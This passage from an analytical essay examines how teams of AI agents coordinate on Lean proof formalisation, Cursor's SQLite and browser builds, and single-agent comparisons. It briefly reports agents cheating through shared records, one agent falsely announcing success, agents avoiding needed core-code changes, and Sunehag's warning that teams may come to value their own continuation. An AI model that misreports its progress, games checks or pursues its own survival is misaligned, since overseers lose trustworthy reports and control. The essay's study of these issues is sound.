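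The agents' early attempts failed. They lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) by DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory that developed the Prove2Me platform they used to solve the problem. The platform keeps a shared graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent that needs work can look up what remains to be proved without asking the others. The agents succeeded once they had a better shared record, and nothing suggests that slow messages caused the early failures.

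Anthropic later repeated the task with 1,000 agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster, and wrote a third as many tokens. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and all of them used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. No researcher directed them. But the model was newer, and Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, so team size explains only part of the improvement.

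The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a blueprint with 108 milestones. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 31 human contributors, so the agents may not have outnumbered the people by much.

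| Work | Agents | Elapsed time | Tokens written | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler singularity | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not published | The problem |
| Navier–Stokes singularity | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | 130 billion | Problem versions, groups, pooled insights |
| Fermat, first run | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | Priorities |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion | 60 statements, 47 proved lemmas |
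| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | Not published | A blueprint and direction |

Axiom's 24 days are better compared with other formalisation efforts than with the decades mathematicians spent on the classification, because the mathematicians had to discover the proof and the agents had to translate it. The Next Web reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant. The agents finished first, but they adapted 106 files from his project and one other. Their 13 million lines are also not yet in a form suitable for Lean's main community library.

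Both people and AI have formalised the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification. The journalist 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that 15 people took six years to formalise it, while FormaTheoria, a system from Tsinghua University, formalised it and three other theorems in about seven months. The people worked more than a decade earlier, with worse tools and less existing formalised mathematics to build on, but the difference is still large.

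FormaTheoria also provides a rare measurement of the speedup from dividing work. It ran 4.2 times as fast when it worked on independent tasks in parallel. Its finished network has 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each depends on the one before has 458 steps. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depends on, unlimited workers could work at most about 66 times as fast as one (30,298/458). Lean loosens that limit by letting an agent assume a lemma and prove what follows from it while another agent is still proving the lemma.

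### Proof as a substitute for trust

Mathematics suits agent teams because checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one. A German prize offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 wrong attempts in its first year, and someone had to find the mistake in each. Wiles presented his proof in 1993. Two months later, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair.

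Human collaborations have often managed by trusting colleagues instead. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* examines the roles of trust and consensus in the classification of finite simple groups. One important gap in that proof took more than twenty years and 1,220 pages to fill. Axiom's agents and staff then had to resolve another 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, the most serious in the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

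An agent that receives a lemma with a Lean proof can run the proof through the checker. The checker rejects a false proof whether the sender is careless or has other aims, so the error uses only some computing time and does not spread. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, cheating spread through the record that agents shared. A checked lemma is also easy to pass on, because other agents can use it without reading its proof.

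This explains the Fermat and classification projects better than it explains Navier–Stokes. OpenAI describes the Lean work as a separate step, done after the agents had found their proof. During the 88 hours before that, the agents may have had to judge one another's partial results by reading them, as human mathematicians do.

Lean also cannot check whether a statement is worth proving. In the first Fermat run, agents usually checked that a statement was true before others started work on it, and caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a lemma that one agent expected to take days, until another noticed that it required a theorem the project had rated at months of work. Such advice is still reliable only if the agent giving it is competent and honest.

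People also have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended, since a computer can certify a proof of the wrong theorem. The checker can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus short proof. Anthropic also had its own proof checked by two independent programs, which makes it less likely that a single bug could mislead everyone. None of these checks helps people understand a proof, and many mathematicians care more about understanding it than about having the problem solved. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

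A proof checker also cannot settle who deserves credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, and OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours of their work. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the company said it did not access the pair's specific user data, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Lean can confirm both teams' theorems, but somebody outside OpenAI would have to examine its training records to answer Buckmaster's question. The competition made the pair publish early, and Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop".

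## A database written by a team of agents

A computer can check a mathematical proof one lemma at a time, but the parts of a program also have to work together, and agents working on different parts often need to change the same file. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has published an unusually frank account of what goes wrong when hundreds of agents write one program.

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin of Cursor describes how, in 2026, teams of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access. They all had the same owner and goal, so conflicting interests can't explain the trouble they had.

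### The test and the scores

Cursor compared two ways of organising the team, giving both the same models and the same amount of time. In both, planners split up the task and workers wrote the code. The new organisation added rules about who decides what, shared design records, ways to settle clashes and several kinds of review. It also used a new version control system, which stores everybody's changes.

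Two of the four teams used a single model throughout, GPT-5.5 in one and Grok 4.5 in the other. The other two paired an expensive planner, Opus 4.8 in one and Fable 5 in the other, with workers running Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5. Cursor scored each database on sqllogictest, a public suite of millions of queries with known answers. Nobody told the agents that the suite existed, and people at Cursor read the code after each run to look for cheating.

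After four hours, the teams under the new organisation passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and those under the old one passed between 11% and 77%. All four new runs later reached 100%. The gap had narrowed by the end, as the old organisation also reached 100% with Fable 5 as planner, and 97% with Opus 4.8. But with Fable 5 it used 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 under the new organisation, and with Opus 4.8 it used 19,013, compared with 4,645.

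A score of 100% does not mean that the agents built a full replacement for SQLite. SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* explains that the suite tests only whether a database gives correct answers. It does not cover speed, simultaneous writes by several users, or transactions, which are groups of changes that must all succeed or all fail. A database could pass every test and still lose data in a power cut. SQLite's source code is also public, so the models had probably been trained on it, even though the agents could not look it up.

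### What Cursor learned from building a browser

The old organisation came out of an earlier project, in which Cursor's agents tried to build a web browser. The first attempt used a single agent, which lost track of what it was doing and announced success far too early. Cursor then tried a group of equals, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Each agent recorded its current task in a shared file and had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents would not claim the same task. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them did only as much work as one to three would.

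Removing the locks did not solve the problem. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that, with nobody in charge, agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. In a smaller project, kiankyars (2026) had six agents build a SQLite-like engine, using lock files to claim tasks. Of their 154 commits (saved changes), 84 (55%) only managed those claims. Claiming a task takes much less work than writing code, so coordination probably took up well below 55% of the agents' effort.

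Cursor got further by separating planners from workers. A planner at the top divided the project and gave large parts to subplanners, which could divide them again. Each worker made its changes in its own copy of the code, then sent the planner one note describing what it had done and any concerns. Workers did not communicate with each other. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak.

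The browser got a mixed reception. embedding-shapes (2026) checked the last 100 commits and reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that none compiled cleanly. Cursor had deliberately tolerated small errors, because when it required every commit to be correct, a single typo could stop the whole team while many agents rushed to fix it. Willison (2026) ran the browser a few days after embedding-shapes's check, when Cursor had made repairs, and reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the pages were legible but had obvious glitches.

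In *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group estimates that programmers of average productivity would need 110 person-years to write that much code. The company rates the code's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees, and expects changes to take about four times as long as in a well-built program. The 110 person-year estimate depends on the amount of code, so padding raises it. In the SQLite experiment, one organisation used six and a half times as much code as the other to pass the same tests.

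The critic embedding-shapes then directed a single agent for three days and got a basic browser in 20,000 lines. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) calls the result "really impressive". Willison opened his own blog in both browsers, and each displayed it mostly correctly. Cursor's project attempted more, but the small browser makes it hard to treat a million lines of code as evidence of what a large team adds.

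### Seventy thousand merge conflicts

The SQLite runs with Grok 4.5 show most clearly what happens when a team works fast but coordinates badly. Under the old organisation, the agents made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the pace under the new organisation. They also had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which arise when two agents change the same code in incompatible ways. Conflicts were still becoming more frequent when Cursor paused the run. Under the new organisation, the agents had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

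In the old run, one file collected 7,771 conflicts from 1,173 agents. If every agent had needed to agree its changes with every other, almost 690,000 pairs would have had to coordinate, which is the problem Brooks described at IBM. In the new run, the worst file had 47 conflicts. The old team split its program into 54 packages, three of which handled SQL, the language for querying databases. The new team settled on nine packages early and never added another.

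The new run's pace works out at about 970 commits in two hours, or one every seven or eight seconds. Cursor's new version control system can handle peaks of around 1,000 commits a second, but the team succeeded at a far slower pace. If the team kept up that pace for four hours, it may have had as many as one conflict for every two commits, compared with about one per commit under the old organisation. On those figures, the drop in conflicts came much more from making fewer changes than from making each change less likely to clash.

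Wei Dai and Rohin Shah had wondered how much an AI company would struggle to coordinate even if all its staff wanted the same thing. The old Grok team clearly struggled in this way. Its members had no rival owners and nothing to gain from undoing each other's work, but they did not know enough about what the others were doing.

### Five failures and their remedies

Lin describes five ways agents interfered with each other's work, and most of Cursor's remedies resemble practices human software teams already use.

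Two planners sometimes built the same thing in different ways without knowing about each other. Cursor told planners to make design decisions themselves and never to hand the same question to two parts of the team. Human companies avoid such overlap by giving each component an owner. But people also discover duplicated work by accident, when a colleague mentions it in a meeting. Agents that work separately have no such chance, so the planner has to divide the work correctly in advance.

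In other cases, planners knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes. They now record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them. Human engineers keep similar records, but often forget to read or update them. In Cursor's system, Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, enforces the references, though it can't check whether the code does what the document requires. Merging the documents is also easier when the planners share a goal, whereas two human managers might keep fighting because each wants a larger department.

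Workers tended to overwrite each other's work or abandon their own when their changes conflicted. A neutral agent now resolves each conflict. Lin had written in January that workers could handle conflicts themselves, and that a central integrator had only created a bottleneck, because hundreds of workers had to go through it. The new arrangement avoids sending all work through one agent. The neutral agent resembles a human arbitrator, but Cursor's workers need it because neither side of a conflict has room to take in the other's reasons, whereas people need arbitrators mainly because each side has something to gain.

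Popular files grew until they slowed everyone down, because many agents each added a little and none was responsible for keeping the files short. Workers can now flag such a file, and Cursor blocks further changes while an outside agent splits it up. Human teams sometimes freeze code for the same reason, but this can cost more because waiting programmers still draw a salary.

The fifth problem was that agents were too cautious. They had learned from working on human projects not to touch core code, even when it needed to change. Cursor now lets an agent deliberately break other parts of the program if it leaves a comment explaining why. Everything that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that gets the error reads the comment and repairs its own part. A human team would normally announce a change like this well ahead because it interrupts a lot of people. It would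 also worry about the effect on customers, but this database had no customers.

Review catches mistakes that these rules let through. Some of Cursor's reviewers see everything a worker did, some see only the result, and some see only the whole codebase. Cursor also tried different models as reviewers. This variety matters more for agents than for people, because copies of one model may overlook the same mistake. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors, only 0.8% (0.2³) get past all three when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they all miss the same errors.

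Lin suspects that review greatly improved the quality of the new runs. But Cursor introduced the remedies and the new version control system together, so nobody can tell from these runs which mattered most.

### Coordinating through notes

Many of these remedies work without direct messages between agents. One agent changes a document or leaves a comment, and another finds it later. Biologists call this *stigmergy*. Termites, for instance, respond to what other termites have built. Cursor took the idea further with a Field Guide, a folder of notes that the agents write and edit. Every new agent automatically receives its main page. A model's weights do not change during the project, so later agents benefit from a surprising discovery only if the agent that made it writes it down.

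The only rule for the guide is a limit on its length. If the guide has *g* tokens and *n* agents read it, the team uses *gn* tokens on reading, so the guide reduces total token use only if it saves the average agent more than *g* tokens. A thousand agents reading a 2,000-token guide use two million tokens. Employees also take time to read a handbook, but they don't reread it before every task.

Other products use the same approach. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* has agents coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. The verifier matters because cheating spread in Vaid's experiments. Lin calls the Field Guide's early results promising but gives no figures for a team without it.

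### Small tasks or many hands

Lin suspects that large agent teams succeed mainly because each agent needs little in its *context*, the text a model can take into account at once, and less because the agents work in parallel. A lone agent has to keep track of the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the code it is writing. At 500 words a page, SQLite's manual alone would fill more than half of a million-token context. When roles are divided, a planner never deals with low-level code and a worker sees only its own small task.

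If Lin is right, Cursor's workers benefit from specialisation because they have less to keep track of, not because they improve with practice as Smith's pin-makers did. Faster messages would add little, since the arrangement depends on sending each worker only what it needs. Lin finds "echoes" of this arrangement in Coase and credits him with arguing that organisations form tiers because coordination costs grow faster than the work. Brooks's pairs fit that argument better than Coase's transaction costs do.

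The SQLite experiment does not test Lin's explanation. Both organisations had planners and workers, so comparing them can't show how much dividing the roles helps. A better test would run the same planners and workers one at a time. If the code were just as good, small contexts would explain its quality, and parallel work would only have saved time.

Cursor also didn't publish a formally graded run by a single agent. It ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", but graded those runs only informally. Those runs probably also used teams, with one model filling every role, because Lin describes the code from the Opus run as the swarm's output. Cursor invites outsiders to inspect the code from that run, so they can't use it to check the scores of the four formally graded teams.

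### Expensive planners, cheap workers

The costs varied much more than the scores. *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, in The Decoder, gives the total costs, including those for the two informal runs.

| Models | Total cost | Graded on the full suite? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $1,339 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 throughout | $1,928 | Yes |
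| Fable 5 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $2,234 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 throughout | $5,153 | Informally |
| GPT-5.5 throughout | $10,565 | Yes |
| Fable 5 throughout | $20,057 | Informally |

Lin argues that a large project needs the best models only at a few moments, such as when dividing up the task and choosing the design. Once a planner has written detailed instructions, a cheaper model can follow them. In the cheapest run, the workers used the vast majority of the tokens but cost $411, while the planner cost about $930. In the GPT-5.5 run, the workers cost $9,373.

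Token use seems to explain much of the gap between those two worker bills, though The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to the price of the models. By its own figures, the GPT-5.5 team used 14.7 billion tokens, 5.7 times the cheapest team's 2.6 billion, at an average price per token only 1.4 times as high. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so the GPT-5.5 workers must have used nearly four times as many as the Composer workers, at a minimum.

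Good planning may account for some of that difference. Fable 5 used far fewer tokens than Opus 4.8 to plan, and its planning cost slightly less even though each token cost about twice as much. But its workers then used several times as many tokens, which made the whole run two-thirds more expensive. Perhaps the shorter plans left the workers with more to figure out. If so, they raised the total cost no matter how quickly the workers received them. Cursor seems to have run each combination only once, though, so some of the difference may be chance.

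### No human team on the same task

All of this evidence comes from Cursor, which has a product to sell. In September 2026, it launched a service in which a coordinator that writes no code directs other agents, and the agents keep shared notes. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* reports that people at Cursor who mainly use the service merge six times as many code changes. The Grok team's 68,000 commits show why a count of changes is a poor measure of useful work.

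Cursor also left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had planned to use. The model's agents went into runaway spirals, and Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts, so it switched to GPT-5.5. The reported scores therefore show how well the new organisation works with models that suit it. Building a database from a detailed manual is also easier to divide and check than deciding what a new product should do. Lin thinks clear descriptions of what people want will be the scarce part of software engineering.

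The closest human comparison is Dolt, a database that its developers test on a version of the same suite. DoltHub's *Getting to one 9 of SQL correctness in Dolt* (2019) reports a rise from 23.9% to 89.9% in two months. Progress then slowed. Dolt reached 99% in 2021 and 99.9% in 2023, according to DoltHub's *Three 9's of Correctness* (2023), and its *100% Correctness* (2024) announced a score of 100% in February 2024.

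The hours the agents took are not comparable with the more than four years people took, and the costs are not comparable either. Dolt's developers were building a commercial product with many features that the suite does not test, and passing the suite was only one of their goals. They also had to match a different database, MySQL. On the other hand, they could see the tests, and some of their early gains came from changing how the tests ran.

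Willison (2026) reports in *sqlite AGENTS.md* that SQLite's own developers do not accept code written by agents. They will accept an agent's bug report if it includes a test that reproduces the bug, which a person can run without trusting the agent.

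## Experiments comparing one agent with many

Cursor compared two ways of running a team but did not test whether either team would beat a single agent with the same resources. Other researchers have tested this directly. The agents in each of their experiments share a goal, so the results mostly concern the overhead of coordination when no agent has a reason to cheat another.

### One agent against four kinds of team

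Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an isolated team, several agents attempted the task without communicating, and a final step joined their answers. In a planner-led team, a planner split up the task and checked the workers' results over several rounds. In a debating team, the agents could all message each other until they agreed. A mixed team had a planner, but its workers could also message each other.

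Every arrangement used the same prompts and tools, and the single agent got more rounds of reasoning to compensate for working alone. One model was unavailable for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with an isolated team | Change with a planner-led team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
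| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Planner-led teams succeeded on 63.1% of the financial tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative improvement of 80.8%. Debating teams did best on web research and office tasks, where they scored 9.2% and 5.6% higher than a single agent. Across all the benchmarks and teams, the average relative change from a single agent was −0.3%.

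On the financial tasks, a lone agent looking into a merger searched the news, then the company's filings, and covered too little ground. A planner-led team gave the regulatory news, the filings and the effects on the business to different agents and then combined what they found. In Minecraft, one agent can craft a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid, and crafting. The planner-led team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the crafting. Their messages took up tokens they could have used for the task. Kim and colleagues rated the two benchmarks almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42), so the difference seems to come from whether the work can be split.

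Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there were fewer failures left to fix and coordination took as much effort as before. They call this their best-supported finding, but I think it is weaker than they suggest. The effect would appear as an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, and that interaction was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for having only six benchmarks. What remained significant was that teams score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher, which is not surprising. The 45% rule was right, however, for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with the software or command-line benchmark.

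The strongest models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. If the 45% rule is right, teamwork helps newer models less on these tasks, and teams will be useful mainly for harder ones.

### How errors spread in a team

| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns per task | Error factor | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | None possible |
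| Isolated team | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Debating team | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Planner-led team | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Mixed team | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

The error factor, estimated from the records of each run, measures how much extra work a team's failures to coordinate caused. Isolated teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for one agent, so their factor of 17 does not mean that they failed 17 times as often.

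Isolated teams did badly because nobody compared the answers, so any agent's mistake went straight into the result. A planner reads each worker's output before using it. Planner-led teams left out a fact they needed in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for agents working alone, and contradicted themselves less often. The mixed team also had a planner, but its extra channels gave agents more chances to misunderstand each other or claim the same work. Still, once Kim and colleagues allowed for the other differences between arrangements, the error factor no longer helped predict which teams succeeded.

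Success levelled off at around 0.4 messages per turn. Beyond that rate, extra messages mostly repeated what the other agents already knew. Faster delivery would have made little difference to these scores, because the agents were limited by how many tokens they could read and write, and a faster message uses just as many.

The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. In the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted, doubling a large team multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3, a little less than the fourfold growth in the number of pairs that Brooks described. They conclude that when more than three or four agents share a fixed budget, each has too little left for thinking. That limit depends on the budget and the model, though. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

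The budgets also don't seem to have matched as closely as Kim and colleagues say. One agent and the planner-led teams succeeded about equally often, but the single agent had three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the teams used about three times as many. If so, the teams had an advantage, which makes their failure to do better on average more telling.

Cursor saved money by pairing an expensive planner with cheap workers. On web research, however, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong planner for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, a weak planner and strong workers scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%. The findings may differ because Cursor's workers had detailed instructions, whereas an agent searching the web has to judge for itself whether a page answers the question.

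### Paying tokens to save time

In Anthropic's 2025 research system, a lead agent sends out other agents to search. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on the company's own test of research tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). But it used 3.75 times as many tokens, so it scored about half as much per token, and the comparison doesn't show how a single agent would have scored with the same number of tokens. The gain in speed was clearer, as Anthropic reported that searching in parallel cut the time for complex research by up to 90%.

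The philosopher Toby Ord has since estimated that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because they worked at the same time, they could in theory finish in about half the time.

Ord's general rule is that *n* agents are worth *n*<sup>*λ*</sup> times the tokens of one. If a single agent needs *T* tokens for a job, a team that does it equally well needs

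*n*<sup>1−*λ*</sup> × *T*

in total, or *T*/*n*<sup>*λ*</sup> for each agent. He finds that ten times as many agents are worth only three to five times as many tokens, which puts *λ* between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.5, sixteen agents use four times the tokens and finish in a quarter of the time, and a hundred use ten times the tokens and finish in a tenth. At 0.7, a team needs only 27 agents and 2.7 times the tokens to be ten times as fast.

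Whether the extra speed is worth the extra money depends on how urgent the work is. Suppose one agent would take two hours and cost $20, while four would take one hour and cost $40. Saving an hour is easily worth $20 to a company whose website is down, but not if the agents are writing a report that nobody will read until Monday.

Economists call the same kind of loss in groups of people "stepping on toes", and Clark thinks that teams of agents behave much like human teams in this respect. Ord had hoped that agents would lose more this way, since that would make a runaway acceleration of AI research less likely. A similar value of *λ* counts against the claim that agents coordinate better than people. However, the human figures describe large groups doing other work, and the comparison would be much stronger if people and agents had done the same tasks.

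These time savings assume that the agents share the work evenly and never wait. If one of the sixteen has to do twice its share, the team takes half as long as one agent instead of a quarter. Some steps also have to wait for others, as in Amdahl's law, so if only three steps are ready, a fourth agent has nothing to do. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks with such dependencies, using a coordinator that adds an agent whenever another step is ready and the current agents have run out of things to do.

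Larger teams may eventually become slower as well as more expensive. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports on teams of different sizes that built web applications. As teams grew, each agent used fewer tokens until there were about eight agents, then more, while the total rose throughout. If all agents write at the same speed, tokens per agent are a rough guide to elapsed time, so larger teams would have taken longer than teams of about eight.

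Ord's rule has no such turning point, but Brooks's pairs do. Suppose that a job takes *W* tokens and that each pair of agents uses *c* tokens to coordinate. Each agent then uses

*W*/*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)/2,

which is smallest when *n* is √(2*W*/*c*). A best size of eight would mean that each pair uses about a thirty-second as many tokens as the job itself. Eight agents would finish in 23% of the time one agent takes, for 1.9 times the tokens. Sixteen would take 30% of the time and use 4.75 times the tokens. A team that avoids coordinating in pairs, as Cursor's does, can grow larger before this happens.

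Some teams save no time. *Many Multi-Agent Systems Are a Workaround, Not a Destination* describes work by Li (2026) at the University of British Columbia, which turned many agent teams into single agents with "skills", or instructions for particular jobs. The single agents produced results of similar quality with 53.7% fewer tokens and in 49.5% less time, so the teams had taken about twice as long. Teams can easily be slower when their roles have to take turns, as a writer and a reviewer do.

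In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) argues that designers make this mistake because they copy human institutions. People split work into departments and committees partly because they have different skills, loyalties and careers, which copies of a model do not have. But passing context between agents still creates extra work and errors. One agent summarises its work, another misreads the summary, and a third has to check the result. Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organisation and also recorded real agents at work. Teams modelled on human organisations often did worse than teams with a lasting shared record that every agent could inspect. The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, but the mathematicians' agents and Cursor's also improved once they had better shared records.

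### Why one system needs the least work

Sunehag compares teams by their *grasp*, which is how well a system performs with each amount of work, given fixed outside information. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by doing a great deal of work, which he calls grind. His claim that a team can need more work than one system with its members' combined resources is based on grasp.

A single system that had everything the team's members have could do each member's job in turn without sending messages, since it would already know what they contained. It would therefore never need more work than the team, so its work is a lower bound for any way of organising the team. The bound doesn't apply to time, because a system that does the jobs one after another may finish much later.

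Organisation can bring a team closer to this bound, but it also takes work. Suppose the pooled system needs 100 units of work for a task, and an unorganised team needs 180 because its members duplicate each other's efforts. An organised team needs 130, including its messages and checks, but setting up the organisation takes another 500. Organisation saves 50 units per task, so after ten tasks it has saved as much work as the setup took. Each task will still take 130 units, 30 more than the pooled system needs, however many the team does.

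Some claims that teams are cheaper seem to contradict this. Kilo, which makes software for coding with agents, says that teams of GPT-6 Astra agents got better results on hard problems at a lower total cost. It gives no figures, but its explanation is that the agents stopped as soon as one of them had the answer.

That could well save work. Suppose half of the possible approaches to a problem take an hour and the other half take a hundred. An agent that picks one at random and sticks to it needs 50.5 hours on average. If four agents each pick one at random and all stop when the first succeeds, they finish in about seven hours on average and use 29 hours of work between them. But a single agent could save just as much work by dividing its time among four approaches. The lower bound comes from the best use of the same resources, not from an agent that sticks to one approach.

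Real agents can fall well short of that for a more mundane reason. Each time an agent takes a step, the model normally has to read everything in its context again. An agent that takes *k* steps, each adding *c* tokens, reads

*ck*(*k* + 1)/2

tokens altogether. With a thousand steps of a thousand tokens each, that is about 500 million. Ten agents that take a hundred steps each read only about 50 million, because none of them has to keep rereading the others' work.

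Doubleword, which sells access to AI models, estimates that one Claude Opus agent would have needed about 300 million tokens, costing $300, to work through a large collection of files. A team of Kimi K2.6 agents did the job with 5.6 million tokens for $6.70. This is not a fair test of teamwork, because the models had different prices and Doubleword stopped the single agent after about 7% of the files and projected the rest. But the single agent had used 95% of its tokens to reread its own transcript. Clearing its context after each file would have avoided most of that rereading, though it would still have taken longer than a team.

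Epoch AI, like Lin at Cursor, sees one advantage of teams in that each agent can work with a small context. A single agent given as many tokens as the whole team would need a longer context than models could handle in 2025, and even a model with a large enough context window can confuse similar pieces of code.

The lower bound also assumes that the resources are already pooled. If each agent works in a different café and knows its own customers, as in Hayek's objection to central planning, the single system first has to collect what they know. Sunehag counts this collecting as work too, because a system has to read and use even a freely available resource.

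Sunehag warns that agents working as a team may also develop shared commitments beyond the tasks their users gave them, including keeping the team going. He prefers one agent, directed by a person, that keeps track of the project and assigns work to other agents. This avoids some of the overhead of agents organising themselves and lets the user decide how to organise the team.

### Training agents to work together

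Most of these experiments used models trained mainly to work alone. Telling such a model to be a manager may be a poor test of what models trained to work as a team could do.

In August 2025, Epoch AI expected developers to replace written instructions for coordinating agents with training, so that models would learn when to divide a task, how many agents to use and how to avoid interfering with each other. At the time, Anthropic's engineers wrote the roles of its research agents into the prompts and specified how many agents to start. Models tended to start fifty agents for a simple job, and Epoch AI expected trial and error to correct this.

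Developers have begun training AI systems to organise teams of agents. In February 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot described Kimi K2.5, whose planner it had trained to start specialised agents and run them in parallel (Doubleword). In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), Mollick, who teaches management, writes that he had expected people would need to design teams of agents as carefully as they build companies, but he now thinks AI can learn to organise work. His essay is informed opinion and doesn't measure how a trained team compares with an equally well-trained single agent.

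That comparison is the important one, because training may improve the single agent too. The best recent evidence is an Anthropic result that the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions in passing. Teams and single agents found similar numbers of security flaws in software when they used the same number of tokens. If that is right, teamwork didn't require extra tokens on this task and could have saved a lot of time. The task suits teams because agents can search different parts of a program without knowing much about each other's progress.

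In Ord's terms, this would be a *λ* of about 1, meaning that sixteen agents use no more tokens than one and finish in a sixteenth of the time. Training could plausibly bring other tasks closer to 1 by reducing duplicated work and useless messages. It should not take a team past 1 unless the single agent uses its tokens badly, because a *λ* above 1 would mean the team needs less total work than the pooled system.

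It is unclear how many tasks would benefit. Epoch AI believes that most economically valuable work can be split into parts that need little shared context, but it calls the share an open problem. Training would help even on the Minecraft tasks, where a good planner would learn not to call in help. It would then do as well as one agent, still taking three turns for the diorite wall.

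## Exchanging internal states instead of text

Agents trained to work together still have to put information into words to share it. Some researchers skip that step and feed numbers from inside one model directly into another. They call this latent communication, and journalists often call it "neuralese". If it works, AI systems could send each other richer messages, and send them faster.

### From words to vectors

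A language model splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a *vector*, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through dozens of layers, and each layer adjusts every token's vector based on the tokens before it. The model then turns the last vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

The layers combine information through *attention*. For each token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are all shorter vectors. It compares the token's query *q* with the key *k*<sub>i</sub> of every token so far, and mixes their values in proportion to

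exp(*q* · *k*<sub>i</sub> / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of a key. In "the cup broke when it fell", the query for "it" may closely match the key for "cup", so the new vector for "it" takes in a lot of information about the cup.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a *key-value cache*, which serves as its working memory of the text. A copy of the model that receives the cache can continue as if it had processed the text itself.

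### Room is not information

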